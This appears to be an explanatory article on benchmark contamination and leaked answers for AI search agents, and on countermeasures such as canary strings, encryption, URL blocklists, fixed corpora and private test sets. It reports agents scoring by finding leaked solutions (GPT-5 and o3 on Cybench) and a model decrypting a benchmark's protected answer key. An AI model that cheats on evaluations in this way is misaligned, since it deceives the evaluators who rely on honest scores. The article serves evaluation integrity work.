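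The hazard ratio for explicit answers ranged from 2.2 to 8.9 across the sets. The highest value comes from HLE-149, where the agent found explicit answers at only five steps, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 2.5 to 32. The ratio for metadata was below 1 on five of the six sets. Question context had no consistent effect on accuracy, but on most sets it made the agent more likely to find an explicit answer later.

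### Many leaks, little inflation

Wang's team also tried three commercial agents on the first 100 MedQA questions and checked by hand whether they opened pages containing both the question and its answer. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened such pages for 60 questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can hardly have changed its score. A weaker agent could have gained far more from the same pages.

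The agent Step Deep Research found leaked answers to nine questions. Valyu, which searches curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found none. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, Valyu found leaked answers to 65 of 100 questions according to the paper's appendix, or 78% according to its main text. So restricting an agent to reputable sources doesn't prevent leaks if the questions come from those sources.

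### Keeping copies off the web

A gated download requires people to register or accept conditions before they get the file. This keeps out automated crawlers and takes honest users a few minutes. Wang's team recommends it, along with terms that forbid sharing the questions. But one careless user can still make the file public. If 5,000 people download a benchmark and each has a one in 1,000 chance of posting it publicly, the chance of at least one public copy is over 99% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993).

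A canary string is a random marker that evaluators put in every copy of a test file so that developers can recognise the file and exclude it from training. It can also help show whether a model has already seen the file. The blog post *The benchmark leak* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes how an evaluator compares the probability that the model gives the canary with those it gives 999 random strings of the same length. If the canary scores higher than all 999, the chance of that happening by luck is one in 1,000.

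Canaries are easy to add, but they work only if people cooperate. Anyone who wants to train on the test can delete them, though the blog post argues that most contamination is accidental. A person who posts a single question on a forum will probably leave the canary out. The probability test needs access to the model's probabilities, and a positive result may only mean that the model learned a well-known canary from a page that quotes it without the questions. A canary also doesn't stop a search agent from opening a page, unless the agent's search tool rejects pages that contain the string.

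Encrypting the answers keeps them out of search results and stops developers from training on readable copies by accident. It adds a step for evaluators when they run the test. It doesn't hide answers that are already elsewhere on the web, and users can still post decrypted copies. Encryption also protects less well against a capable agent than against accidents. In 2026 a model under test recognised the benchmark and recovered its protected answers, according to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026).

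### Blocking leaks during the test

If copies are already on the web, an evaluator can stop the agent from opening them. Anthropic's blocklist for HLE rejected any web address that contained a listed pattern, both in the search results and in the tool that opened pages.

Blocking a whole site also removes its useful pages, but blocking a single page leaves copies at other addresses. Anthropic had to block three addresses for the HLE paper, all on the same site. Someone also has to find each leak before it can be blocked, so a blocklist works best together with a review of the agent's logs.

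A date limit hides pages published after a certain day, such as the benchmark's release. It should hide later copies and discussions, but not exam answers that were online before the benchmark existed. Date filters also let some later information through, as they do in replayed forecasts. The agent also can't use any legitimate page published since the cut-off, so the test becomes less realistic each year.

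The US standards institute NIST has looked for leaks and other cheating in its own tests. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report that agents succeeded by finding leaked solutions in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 0.1% of those from SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. These are minimum figures, since the review may have missed cases. On Cybench, NIST found three such successes by GPT-5, one by o3 and none by the other models. GPT-5 and o3 were among the newer and more capable models reviewed, so the problem may grow as models improve.

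NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends matching web access to the task. NIST now runs coding tests offline and lets agents in hacking tests install software and visit approved sites. It also advises evaluators to state the rules in the instructions and enforce them, for example by failing any attempt that breaks one. But NIST accepts that some tasks need the open web, and that open access may also give the most realistic picture of what a model can do. GPQA can be run offline with little loss, since models answer most of its questions without looking anything up, but a test of web search can be run offline only if the evaluator supplies the pages.

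NIST suggests using several AI reviewers to check logs, giving them the intended solutions, and having people check what they flag. Wang's team spent only $221 on its AI judge, or about three cents a question. A bigger obstacle than cost is that many commercial agents show only their final answer and a list of links, so outsiders cannot tell when an agent found a leaked answer or whether it used it.

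### Searching a fixed collection

An evaluator can also replace the live web with a fixed collection of pages. Every agent then searches the same material, and nobody can add a leaked answer later. This doesn't help if a model learned the answers in training, or if the collection already contains a copy of the test.

*Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares two such versions of BrowseComp. BrowseComp-Plus has 830 questions and 100,195 documents, about 120 per question. An agent searching these documents has far fewer wrong pages to rule out than one searching the web, which removes much of what made the original questions hard.

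Yang's team therefore built BrowseComp-Wikipedia, which has about 25.6 million documents from English Wikipedia. The larger collection restores many of the misleading pages, but only 232 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions remain. With so few questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Wikipedia is also tidier than the web, where an agent has to deal with broken links, contradictory pages and odd file formats. Even so, the single-query search program that the team built for the test found only about 36% of the relevant pages in its top 100 results.

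A fixed collection is useful for comparing models or search methods, because any difference in score comes from the system. It is less useful for testing whether a question is Google-proof, since someone searching the whole web might find the answer on a page outside the collection. Anthropic reported results on BrowseComp-Plus for Claude Opus 4.5 but used the original BrowseComp for Opus 4.6.

### Private questions and outside checks

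The strongest protection is not to publish the questions. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST began a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers cannot see, starting with quantum science, genomics and public-safety video.

A private set can also reveal leaks in a public one. If both are equally hard and a model does much better on the public questions, it has probably seen some of them. But this comparison is imprecise when the sets are small. If a model scores 90% on 200 public questions and 80% on 100 private ones, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 9 points.

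Private questions don't stay completely private once someone uses them. To test a company's model, an evaluator usually has to send the company the questions, and the company may record them. Truong and colleagues contrast this with school exams, where candidates can remember only part of what they see. The company doesn't receive the answer key, but it could pay experts to answer the questions. A search agent may also expose the questions by typing parts of them into a search engine. An evaluator can avoid both risks by running an open model on their own computers without web access, but the leading commercial models can't be run this way.

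Secrecy also makes mistakes and favouritism harder to detect. A company that runs a private benchmark may also sell services to the developers it ranks, and outsiders cannot check whether the questions favour its customers. Truong and colleagues propose keeping the questions and answer key private while publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it measures this. The SAT, the American college admissions test, works roughly this way.

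This would let outsiders judge whether a test measures something useful, but not whether each answer is right. Recchia's specialists and FutureHouse could question the answer keys of GPQA and HLE only because they had the questions and answers. If both benchmarks had been private, their owners would have had to find the errors themselves.

NIST suggests that evaluators publish logs for a representative part of a test and keep the rest private, or give the solutions only to people who ask for them. The owner of a private benchmark could also let outside experts check 100 randomly chosen questions under a confidentiality agreement. At GPQA's rate of about $25 a check, having two experts check each question would cost $5,000. If they found eight wrong answer keys, the error rate for the whole set would probably be between 4% and 15%. If one of the experts leaked the questions, the owner would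 have to replace only those 100.
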